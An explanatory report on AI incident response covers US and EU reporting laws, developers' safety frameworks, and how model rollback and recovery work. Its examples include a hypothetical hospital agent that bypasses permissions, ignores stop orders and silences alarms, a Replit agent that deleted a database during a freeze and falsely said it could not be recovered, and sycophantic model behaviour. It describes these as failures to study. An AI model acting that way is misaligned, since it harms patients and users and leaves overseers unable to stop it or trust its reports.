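California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, these developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent. ZwillGen, a law firm, summarises such incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control. Biased or flattering answers from a chatbot would probably not qualify.

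Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier safety framework that addresses how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and Zhang and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Polk, it requires the largest developers to implement, publish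 and follow a framework. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits outside audits and lowers the fines first proposed.

The main remaining difference is the reporting deadline, which in New York is 72 hours. Berman and Oberfield (2025), writing before the final amendments in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If that is still the rule, a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

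Neither state requires a recovery plan. A framework has to address incident response, but a company could meet that requirement by describing how it detects and contains incidents, without explaining how it would bring back a withdrawn model or who would compensate users. SB 53 also has no "kill switch" requirement, unlike SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. A company could voluntarily add recovery rules to its framework, but it would then risk a penalty for breaking them, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

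New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the department might later ask for more detail.

### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer sells hospitals an agent to manage their equipment. In February 2027, after a routine update, the agent gets around its permission limits, ignores orders to stop and silences alarms on several wards. Patients in Los Angeles and New York suffer serious injuries, and a patient in Lisbon dies. The developer learns of this at 9 a.m. on a Monday and concludes at once that its agent was responsible. The same version is still running in other hospitals. The developer has signed the EU's code, and the incident meets both California's and New York's definitions.

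| Time | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Clock starts | Clock starts | Clock starts; restrict, withdraw or recall the model if its systemic risk is no longer acceptable |
| 24 hours | Report due, because people are in imminent danger | Nothing due yet | Nothing due yet |
| 72 hours | Nothing further due | Report due | Nothing due, unless the failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure (2 days) |
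| Day 15 | Last day for the standard incident report | Nothing further due | Report on the death was due on day 10; reports on the serious injuries are due now |

The most urgent step is to suspend the agent everywhere, but nothing in the table sets a deadline for this. The developer would presumably do it within the hour to protect the patients and itself. It might then argue that the danger had passed and California's 24-hour rule no longer applied, but reporting anyway would be safer.

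By Wednesday, the company's engineers may still be trying to reproduce the failure while its lawyers prepare the New York report. The same few people probably understand both the model and the incident, so a recovery plan would need to assign the reports to someone who isn't also repairing the agent. It would also need a single record of events so the company doesn't give three authorities different accounts.

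Suppose the repair is ready on day 6. Under the two state laws, the developer could switch the agent back on that day, as long as this was consistent with its published framework. Under the EU code, the developer would first have to complete a full risk assessment if the repair had materially changed the model. Article 20 would not yet apply. If the agent counted as a safety component of a medical device, the Article 20 duty would start in August 2028.

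### Notice without repair

US state law gives authorities early notice of an incident but little control over the recovery, although the federal government has used export controls to force one withdrawal. The EU has powers over repair, but its broadest repair duty does not apply for another year and covers only high-risk systems. China's main rules for generative AI have gone further on unlawful content since 2023 and, unlike TC260's guidelines, are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 requires providers to remove the content promptly, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report to the authorities. This duty to repair the model was written for content control and does not deal with compensation.

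One argument for mandatory recovery plans is that the 24 hours after an incident are too short for a developer to build the capacity to recover. Voluntary commitments have also proved unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so, and that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems (roughly, that a company gains little by stopping alone). A legal requirement would ease that problem because it would also bind competitors. Zhang and colleagues argue for binding frameworks on similar grounds, but they focus on preventing catastrophes, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

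One argument against requiring recovery plans is that little is known about what a good plan contains. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were late, and a recovery mandate could be delayed for the same reason. Companies might also write plans just to satisfy inspectors. Zhang and colleagues cite research by Schuett suggesting that the high cost of pausing development encourages superficial compliance. Frimpong warned that records of withdrawn systems could become evidence against a company in court, and a detailed recovery plan could too. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes a tension between state rules and the Trump administration's preference for a single federal law, and more state rules would add to it.

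These objections are stronger against a law that prescribes how to repair a model than against one that requires basic preparation. A legislature could require each large developer to name who may approve a model's return to service, decide in advance what evidence that person needs, rehearse the process, and notify the authority when the model returns. None of these requirements depends on a technical standard for repair. They would not guarantee a good decision, but an authority that now receives only an incident report would also learn why the developer returned the model to service.

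## What developers disclose about their plans, and how plans are rehearsed

Developers publish little of their incident response plans, so outsiders depend largely on the companies' own statements. These statements may support the claim that a plan exists, that it is good, or that staff have tried it. A company can show that a plan exists by describing it, but outsiders would have to read the plan to judge its quality, and only a rehearsal or a real incident can show whether staff can carry it out.

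### Answers to the AI Safety Index survey

The most direct evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and its earlier editions. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has independent experts grade AI companies, and sends the companies a survey about matters they have not made public. One question asks which of these emergency capabilities a company has:

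- It can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has successfully tested this in the last 12 months.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict features such as web browsing worldwide, and has tested this in the same period.
- It has held at least one full live drill or simulation in the past 12 months.
- It has a formal plan with triggers, a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock.
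- It has a 24-hour protocol for contacting the relevant government agencies.

A company could meet all five criteria without having decided who may restore a withdrawn model or what it owes its users. Twelve hours is also a long time for a rollback at a large service. One that gives a thousand harmful answers a day, as in the earlier example, would give about 500 more before the rollback was complete.

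The table combines three rounds of answers, from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (July 2025), its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), and the 2026 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Four of the five, but no drill | All five | All five |
| OpenAI | Written statement | Written statement | Written statement |
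| Anthropic | No survey response | Links to its policies | Links to its policies |
| xAI | Tested rollback and tested restrictions only | No published answer to this question | No survey response |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | No published answer to this question | No published answer to this question |
| Meta | No survey response | No survey response | No published answer to this question |

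Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave the most complete answer, but it is hard to judge how reliable that answer is. The company ticked the boxes without giving a date, scenario or result for its drill. It also changed its answer to another question. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it, but in 2026 it answered that it had not published one yet. The company may have read the question differently the second time. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

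OpenAI answered the institute in its own words instead of ticking boxes. It said that it could roll back models globally and restrict functions such as tool use, and that it had escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. As an example, it cited its rollback of an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after finding the new version overly flattering. This is better evidence than a ticked box because it shows that the mechanism worked at least once on a public service. In its answer, OpenAI didn't say how long the rollback took or mention any drill.

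The institute asked whether the company had tested a rollback in the previous 12 months, and OpenAI's 2026 answer also doesn't establish that it had. In both 2025 rounds OpenAI wrote that it had used the mechanism "within the last year". In 2026 it changed this to "last year" and kept most of the surrounding text.

Anthropic answered the Future of Life Institute's survey by referring to its published documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework of February 2026, gives more detail about roles than the survey answer. According to the institute, the framework provides for notifying an "AI Incident Commander", assembling a response team with subject experts, and reporting to authorities within legal deadlines. For an earlier edition, the institute had looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks and found no information for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic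 wrote the new framework partly to comply with California's SB 53, so the law seems to have led to at least some disclosure.

The gaps in the table are harder to interpret. A blank answer from Google DeepMind or Meta doesn't mean that the company has no plan, and both have large engineering organisations that presumably roll back software routinely. xAI's entry is a little more informative because the company reported a tested rollback in July 2025 but left the boxes for a drill and a formal plan empty. It has not updated that answer since. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that did not complete the 2026 survey.

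### Withdrawal and return in frontier safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks let outsiders check a company's commitments directly, although a commitment is weaker evidence than a test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks. In an earlier edition, *Common Elements* (2025), METR found that the frameworks commonly include conditions for halting deployment, under which a developer stops deploying a model if dangerous capabilities emerge before the right safeguards are ready. These conditions cover capabilities such as helping to make a biological weapon, so a chatbot that encourages delusions would not trigger them, however many users it harmed.

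Anthropic and OpenAI have published the two largest sets of commitments on incidents. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the current version of that policy (2026), and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Framework and date | Withdrawing a deployed model | Who decides | Conditions for return | Users and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, 14 May 2025 (superseded) | Yes, if interim measures cannot reduce the risk enough | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The model may return once it meets the required safety standard | Prefer interim measures that change customers' experience least |
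| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No specific commitment; delays to development and deployment in some competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and a trust in some cases | None for a withdrawn model | No redress or recovery budget |
| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | No specific commitment; response teams contain incidents "if necessary" | Response teams, with no named person | None for a withdrawn model | No redress or recovery budget |

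Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to a recovery plan. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers, monitoring more closely, or using a less capable model for one subject. If these were not enough, it would withdraw ("de-deploy") the model, replace it with a fallback model below the dangerous capability level, and bring the original back once the safeguards met the standard.

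To meet the standard, staff had to show that attackers with realistic access were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, that the company would find and fix new jailbreaks promptly, and that it had specified in advance what evidence would show the system was operating within the accepted risk. They compiled this in a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. These two made the decision and then shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, so this procedure was less independent than the vaccine-trial model that O'Brien and colleagues described. Such restrictions covered only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic expected to need them rarely.

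OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan but has published only a summary of it, in a framework explaining how the company meets the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as an AI safety incident, set its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact, and contain the incident where necessary. Longer-term fixes follow, and the company "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". This wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion over a review that most published guidance treats as a normal step after an incident. The summary ends with reporting to authorities and does not cover how a model returns to service.

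Two other provisions in OpenAI's framework could help with that decision. Before deploying a model, the company documents why it considers the risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. If an incident matched one of those conditions, staff would have a written reason to reopen the original approval. OpenAI also plans lighter evaluations at certain points, such as the release of an updated model, to determine whether the model needs more safeguards. A repaired model might go through one of these, which would be quicker than a full risk assessment but might miss a fault that the repair introduced.

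This framework is less clear about who has the final word at OpenAI, and refers readers to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for details of how the company governs deployment. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that advises on whether a model's risks are acceptable. If leadership can overrule the group before a launch, it could presumably do so before a relaunch too.

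The evidence on other developers is mostly second-hand. Google DeepMind told the institute in 2026 that it had fully implemented version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, but the institute could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Under the framework, Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 (2026), provides for updating a model's preparedness report after a major incident, which would at least create a public record. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach of its risk thresholds to a deployment decision, though its evidence on xAI's policy came from a version dated August 2025.

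The institute concluded that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. It was assessing risk management in general, but a decision to return a system to service depends on all three.

### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to having adequate safeguards before training or deploying more dangerous models, whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if it fell short. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to following those recommendations on its own.

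One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that the capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that some of the safeguards it would need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report, according to which the strongest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

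In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

In place of the old commitment, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, against which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months. It still commits to delays in two situations, both involving models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The first delay can end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the model has not become safer. In an April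 amendment, the company added that it may consider pausing in other cases too.

Critics on the Future of Life Institute's review panel called the industry's retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks in general. Their criticism also covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute recommends that Anthropic reverse its change, and sees a contradiction in the company weakening its commitments while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns more sharply about catastrophe. The institute is not a neutral observer, since it has organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its panel still gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-minus, the highest grade of any company.

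Anthropic's reasoning is fairly persuasive about pausing frontier research unilaterally, if one accepts that its competitors would continue. It is much less persuasive about withdrawing a faulty product, because a model that harms its users does so whatever competitors do. Some of those users would, however, move to a rival's model that might be no better.

The revision also removed provisions that have little to do with competition. Version 3.4 omits the 2025 policy's commitment to replace a dangerous model and its condition for bringing that model back. It also omits the commitments to develop procedures for incidents and to "run exercises to ensure our readiness". A company can rehearse its own emergency procedures without its competitors' cooperation. Anthropic may have moved some of this work into its compliance framework, where the incident commander appears, and it may still hold exercises.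 But it no longer publicly commits to exercises in the policy that its board approves and an outside party checks for compliance about once a year.

Under Anthropic's new policy, each risk report must discuss noteworthy cases in which the company's safeguards departed, even temporarily, from its earlier description of them. A week-long failure of a safety classifier should therefore appear in the next report if the failure mattered to catastrophic risk. In some circumstances, independent reviewers must also examine the report and publish their comments. As a result, outsiders can learn more about Anthropic's current safeguards than they could under the 2025 policy, but less about what the company would do if those safeguards failed.

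Calls for a pause have a similar gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if other companies do the same. The institute objects that the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge. A recovery plan for a single product must define the same things, and a company could do so for its own model without waiting for an international agreement.

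### Rehearsals

The exercises outsiders know most about did not test whether a developer could withdraw its own model. CISA's 2024 exercise dealt with AI security incidents. In-Q-Tel's scenario of a biased deepfake detector is closer to a malfunction, because participants must deal with a model that people have already relied on. Both can help show whether people agree on what has happened and who should act.

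A tabletop exercise can't establish how long a rollback takes or whether a fallback model can handle the traffic. Participants might agree within ten minutes to switch every customer to last year's model, and the exercise would count as a success even if the company no longer had enough chips assigned to that model. A live drill would reveal the shortage. The institute's survey therefore has separate questions about tested rollbacks, live drills and written plans.

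Developers' published answers contain almost no results from such tests. Z.ai reported a drill and a successful rollback test, and xAI reported a rollback test in 2025, but neither company described what happened. OpenAI cited an actual rollback as evidence. Anthropic's 2025 policy listed three types of incident the company would prepare for: a model reaching a dangerous capability level during training, a security incident involving model weights, and a severe jailbreak or vulnerability in a deployed model. Preparation for the last type included restricting access in an emergency. In all three cases, the preparation was about stopping or limiting something, and the policy did not mention rehearsing a model's return to service.

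A developer could publish the results of a drill without revealing much. It could report how long staff took to reach someone with authority, how long the last users stayed on the failed version, which products the switch disrupted, and what the company changed afterwards. Details that would help attackers should stay confidential, but an independent reviewer could still check the logs and publish a conclusion. Similarly, Anthropic's outside reviewers may see material that the public version of a risk report omits.

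The decision to return a model to service is easier to rehearse because the exercise needs no live traffic. A developer could give the person who approves the return a realistic file in which the repair passes the general tests, the original failure has not recurred in 5,000 attempts, a large customer is threatening to leave, and one engineer thinks the cause is still unknown. The developer would learn whether that person asks for more evidence and whether anyone has the authority to refuse.

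## How a model rollback works, and what it cannot undo

The developers that report testing a rollback have not described the test, but engineering papers and Anthropic's postmortems show what a rollback involves. Switching users back to an earlier version of a model can take minutes if the developer saved everything that version needs and kept enough chips to run it. Even then, the rollback changes only what the model does afterward.

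### Saving a version that will still run

The developer has to save more than the weights. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, treats the whole recorded configuration as the unit of rollback. For a chatbot, this would include the system prompt, safety classifier and tool settings. If engineers restored last month's weights but kept this month's system prompt, they would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

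Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, writes that a recovery package may also need the versions of outside tools, the switches that turn features on and off, the rules for routing requests, and a note on whether the old version can read the current format of stored memory. Lonkar also wants developers to test the procedure in advance. Engineers should probably reload the checkpoint after every major change to the serving software, because a checkpoint that no longer loads is of little use in an emergency.

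*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the version of the model, prompt, tool software and policy with each of an agent's actions. Without these records, investigators may know that an agent did something harmful but not which configuration to remove.

### Staged release

A developer can first try a new version in a shadow deployment, in which the model answers copies of live requests but users never see the answers. The next step is a canary release, the first stage of a staged release. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests trying a changed prompt on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if quality measures or user satisfaction fall.

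Suppose, for example, that a new version has a fault in one of 10,000 conversations, on a service that handles 10 million conversations an hour. As in the earlier testing example, the chance of at least one faulty conversation among *n* is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 30,000 conversations. A 1% release handles 100,000 conversations an hour, so it reaches that number in 18 minutes. The table shows the harm if engineers take two hours to notice the fault and switch back.

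| Share of users on the new version | Conversations in two hours | Expected faulty conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 20 |
| 10% | 2 million | 200 |
| 100% | 20 million | 2,000 |

The 18-minute estimate is right only if someone recognises the first faulty conversation. If monitoring catches only one in 20 faulty conversations, engineers need about 600,000 conversations for a 95% chance of at least one alert. That takes six hours at 1%, and about 60 conversations will have gone wrong by then.

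Monitoring can miss problems with a new release. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic deploys changes to small canary groups first, but that its checks missed three faults in its serving software in August 2025. Its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. A two-day canary also can't reveal harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, such as a user's growing delusion.

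Comparing the new version with the old one can mislead engineers. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that users' requests may be changing during the comparison. It is therefore safer to compare the two versions over the same hours than to compare the new version with last week's results.

### From the trigger to the restored version

The developer should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests automatic triggers such as alerts about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. Lonkar wants a written stop condition and someone with explicit authority to stop the release, and warns against repeating a statistical test designed for a single use. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and engineers run it on fresh data every hour for 48 hours, they have a 91% chance of at least one false alarm about a good version.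 They need either a method designed for repeated checks or a simple limit, such as stopping at the third confirmed case.

Once someone starts the rollback, the routing software sends new requests to the old version. Conversations already under way are harder to handle. If the old version takes one over, its input includes the failed version's answers, and it may build on them. Closing the conversation avoids this, but the user may lose hours of work.

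Engineers then check the restored version. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), whose case study is robots and other embodied agents, calls for rechecking the state of the system's policies after a rollback. The same check makes sense for a chatbot, because the old configuration may lack permission limits or jailbreak defences that the developer added later.

The faulty change may also affect several models. Anthropic rolled back one change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025, but did not do so for Opus 3 until 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same bug. It also rolled the change back for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there. This was sensible because the fault came and went depending on unrelated conditions, so failing to reproduce it was weak evidence that Sonnet 4 was unaffected.

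Finally, the developer has to remove the failed version wherever other companies offer it. Anthropic sells access to its models directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It deployed a fix for a separate routing fault on 4 September 2025, but didn't finish rolling it out to its own platform and Vertex AI until 16 September, or to Bedrock until 18 September. This was a repair rather than a rollback, and the fault affected few requests on the partners' platforms. Still, a plan that ends recovery when the developer's own app works again could end it too early.

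### Spare computing capacity

An old version can take over quickly only if its weights are already loaded onto chips. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so the company splits each copy across tens of chips or more. During a 1% release, the old version can take over quickly because it is still running on nearly all the machines. After a full release, the developer has to either pay for idle chips to keep the old version loaded or accept a slower rollback.

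Suppose, as an invented example, that a service needs 1,000 groups of chips, each holding one copy of the model. If the developer keeps another 1,000 groups loaded with the old version, it can switch all users at once, but its hardware costs twice as much. If it keeps no spares, engineers must take groups out of service and reload them, perhaps 100 at a time. At 15 minutes a batch, the rollback takes two and a half hours, assuming the other 900 groups can carry the full load. At the fault rate and traffic in the earlier example, about 1,250 more conversations go wrong in that time.

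To spend less, the developer could keep only 100 spare groups, enough to move a tenth of its users immediately, starting with those most at risk. It could also keep the old version loaded for the first week or two after a release, when many faults are likely to surface, and then free the chips but keep the files. If there is too little capacity for the old version, a smaller fallback model could serve some users in the meantime.

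### A simulation of agents that update themselves

Some agents now change their own prompts, memories and tools, which gives developers many more versions to accept or reject. Lonkar proposes a strict rule for accepting such updates and tests it in a simulation, without a real agent.

Under the rule, the developer freezes a proposed update and evaluates it on fresh data. The update must improve at least one main objective by a set minimum. It must also keep every protected ability within a set margin of its level in a fixed reference version, or above it, and pass mandatory checks, such as those on permissions. If it meets all these conditions, it goes to a canary release.

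The rule also corrects for an evaluator that overrates updates. The developer scores a separate sample with both the everyday evaluator and a more trusted procedure, such as human review, and estimates the everyday evaluator's bias from the difference. The score that counts is then

observed improvement − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − estimated bias − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

where *n* and *m* are the sizes of the two samples, and *e* and *c* are the permitted chances of error for each. The square roots are safety allowances for the luck of the draw. Lonkar makes *e* and *c* smaller with every new update, so that the chance of ever accepting an update that fails the requirements stays below 5%. A "naive" rule for comparison omits the last two terms and trusts the evaluator.

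Each simulated campaign offered ten updates, each equally likely to be good or harmful. Good updates raised the true main score by 0.25, and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The minimum improvement was 0.05. Lonkar ran 3,000 campaigns for each combination of evaluator bias and sample size. The table shows the results for samples of 5,000 observations.

| Evaluator's bias | Campaigns in which the naive rule accepted a harmful update | Campaigns in which the strict rule did | Good updates the strict rule accepted |
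|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 2,997 of 3,000 | 0 | 65.7% |

With a bias of 0.25, a harmful update appears to improve the score by 0.15, well above the minimum. With a bias of 0.10, it appears to change nothing, so the naive rule rejects it. About one campaign in 1,000 would contain only good updates by chance, so at the higher bias the naive rule probably accepted a harmful update in every campaign that contained one.

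The strict rule avoided this but rejected between a quarter and a half of the good updates, while the naive rule accepted them all. With 5,000 observations, the two safety allowances together lower each score by roughly 0.13 to 0.19, which leaves even a good update close to the minimum. With 20,000 observations in each sample, the strict rule accepted every good update.

Lonkar calculates that for a smaller improvement, 0.10 above the minimum, a developer might need about 85,000 observations per measure for the first update and 232,000 for the hundredth. Most of these observations need a verdict from the trusted procedure, which would be a lot of work for human reviewers. The correction also fails if its sample is unrepresentative. When the true bias was 0.25 but the calibration sample showed only 0.05, the strict rule accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns.

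The near-total failure of the naive rule shows how a biased evaluator can let bad updates pass a test that looks careful. If a developer used the same evaluator to monitor the canary release, the monitoring might not trigger a rollback either. Lonkar chose the effects and biases, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often real developers accept bad updates.

### What agents have already done

If an agent has paid an invoice or deleted a file, rolling the model back to an earlier version does not reverse the payment or recover the file. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever is responsible for the repair must already have the authority to write it back. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. A leaked document fails the last condition even if the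 agent deletes it a minute later.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they put 115, or 57%, in the class that is hardest to undo. These labels are drafts, and when one author reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched them, while 67 of the other 73 placed the tool in a harder-to-undo class. So the exact share is uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think it is much too high.

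When an action cannot be undone exactly, the developer may be able to compensate for it, for example by refunding a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says developers should pair each action with a compensating one in advance, and require explicit authorisation for actions that have none, such as sending an email. Few systems seem to do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. It also warns that an agent may repeat its actions after a restart, so it could pay the same invoice twice if the recovery is careless.

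Restoring data can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A merging method removed only the agent's edit when the two were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. The longer a developer waits before restoring a customer's files, the more good work a simple restore is likely to erase.

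### The Replit database

People can also give up on recovery too early. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In posts quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked after all. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that saved checkpoints had reversed the mistake and that the agent had hallucinated. Replit responded by having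 the agent search the company's documentation before answering such questions. A recovery plan would be safer if it required staff to check the backups themselves, whatever the failed system reports.

This database was recoverable, contrary to what was believed, but recovery has limits. Replit's *Data recovery* page now offers 7 or 28 days of history for live databases, depending on the plan, so a customer who notices a deletion after five weeks is too late. A customer who needs to restore both the database and the app's code has to do so separately and match the two by hand.

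Other users had less to restore from. The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that an agent at the startup PocketOS deleted the live database and the backups kept on the same storage. Recovery from an older backup took more than 30 hours, and staff rebuilt recent records from payment emails and calendars. In all these cases the outcome depended on where the backups were and how old they were, and rolling back the model behind the agent would not have restored any records.

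### Stored memories

A fault in a product's memory can persist after a model rollback. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should cover a bad memory and also any summaries, learned skills, permissions and cached plans derived from it. For example, if a false note that a customer is vegetarian has already shaped a saved meal plan, deleting the note does not change the plan.

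Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, compared ways to repair the effects of an agent's faulty memories. They planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer support tasks, gave each repair method a list of the faulty ones, and checked whether the agent then answered correctly. Wiping the whole memory fixed 40.7% of cases but deleted every good memory. Their own method, which traces what depended on the faulty memory and redoes only the steps that matter for the answer, fixed 85.3% and kept all the good memories.

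However, 26.6% of those repaired cases failed again when the researchers repeated the last request with the repaired memory. Redoing most of the steps cut this to 7.1% but took about four times as many calls to the model. The experiment was also easier than a real incident, because someone had already found the faulty memories. It barely tested the cleanup of derived memories, because the method examined 143 of them and kept 141 after finding independent support for them.

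Restoring a saved version of the memory is simpler. According to *ChronoMem* (2026), Google's Vertex AI can restore an earlier version of an individual memory, whereas ChronoMem restores the whole memory to an earlier point. Restoring individual memories requires knowing which ones are bad. Restoring the whole memory doesn't, but it also removes whatever the product has correctly learned about users since that point.

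### Customers' adjustments

Businesses adapt their products to the model they use, and a rollback can break those adaptations. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that each model behaves slightly differently, and that it started tuning its coding tool a few weeks before it released Opus 4.7. Customers who did similar work would have to undo it after a rollback, perhaps within an hour and without warning. Those who had trained their own variant of the new version could not simply transfer that training to the old one.

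A developer can reduce this problem by telling customers which version it would roll back to and keeping that version available for them to test. Customers could then save settings for both versions. Keeping the older version available also takes computing capacity, but much less than a full set of spares.

### Downloaded weights

A developer that has published a model's weights can roll back its own service but not other people's copies. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions they propose "largely unenforceable" for open models. The developer can publish a corrected version, warn users and ask hosting sites to remove the old files. But variants that others have built from the old files may contain the same fault, and the developer may not know how many copies are still running.

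Once a developer has published a model's weights, recovery depends on users choosing to update. People who run the model for ordinary work have a reason to update if the fault affects them, but someone who downloaded it because it helps with cyberattacks does not. The best time to find a fault is therefore before publication. A developer could first offer the model only through its own service, where it can still stage the release and roll the model back, and publish the weights after some months without a serious incident. This would not reveal faults that appear only when users retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

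### Rollback compared with other repairs

| Repair | Speed | Reach | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes if the old version is loaded, otherwise hours | Everything the update changed, wherever the developer controls access | Loses the update's improvements; may bring back old faults |
| System prompt | Minutes to edit, longer to test | Only products that use that prompt | May make other tasks worse |
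| Filter or safety classifier | Fast for a simple filter, slower for a new classifier | Only the requests and answers it recognises | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Retraining | Usually the slowest | Can change the underlying behaviour | May introduce new faults or hide the old one from monitors |

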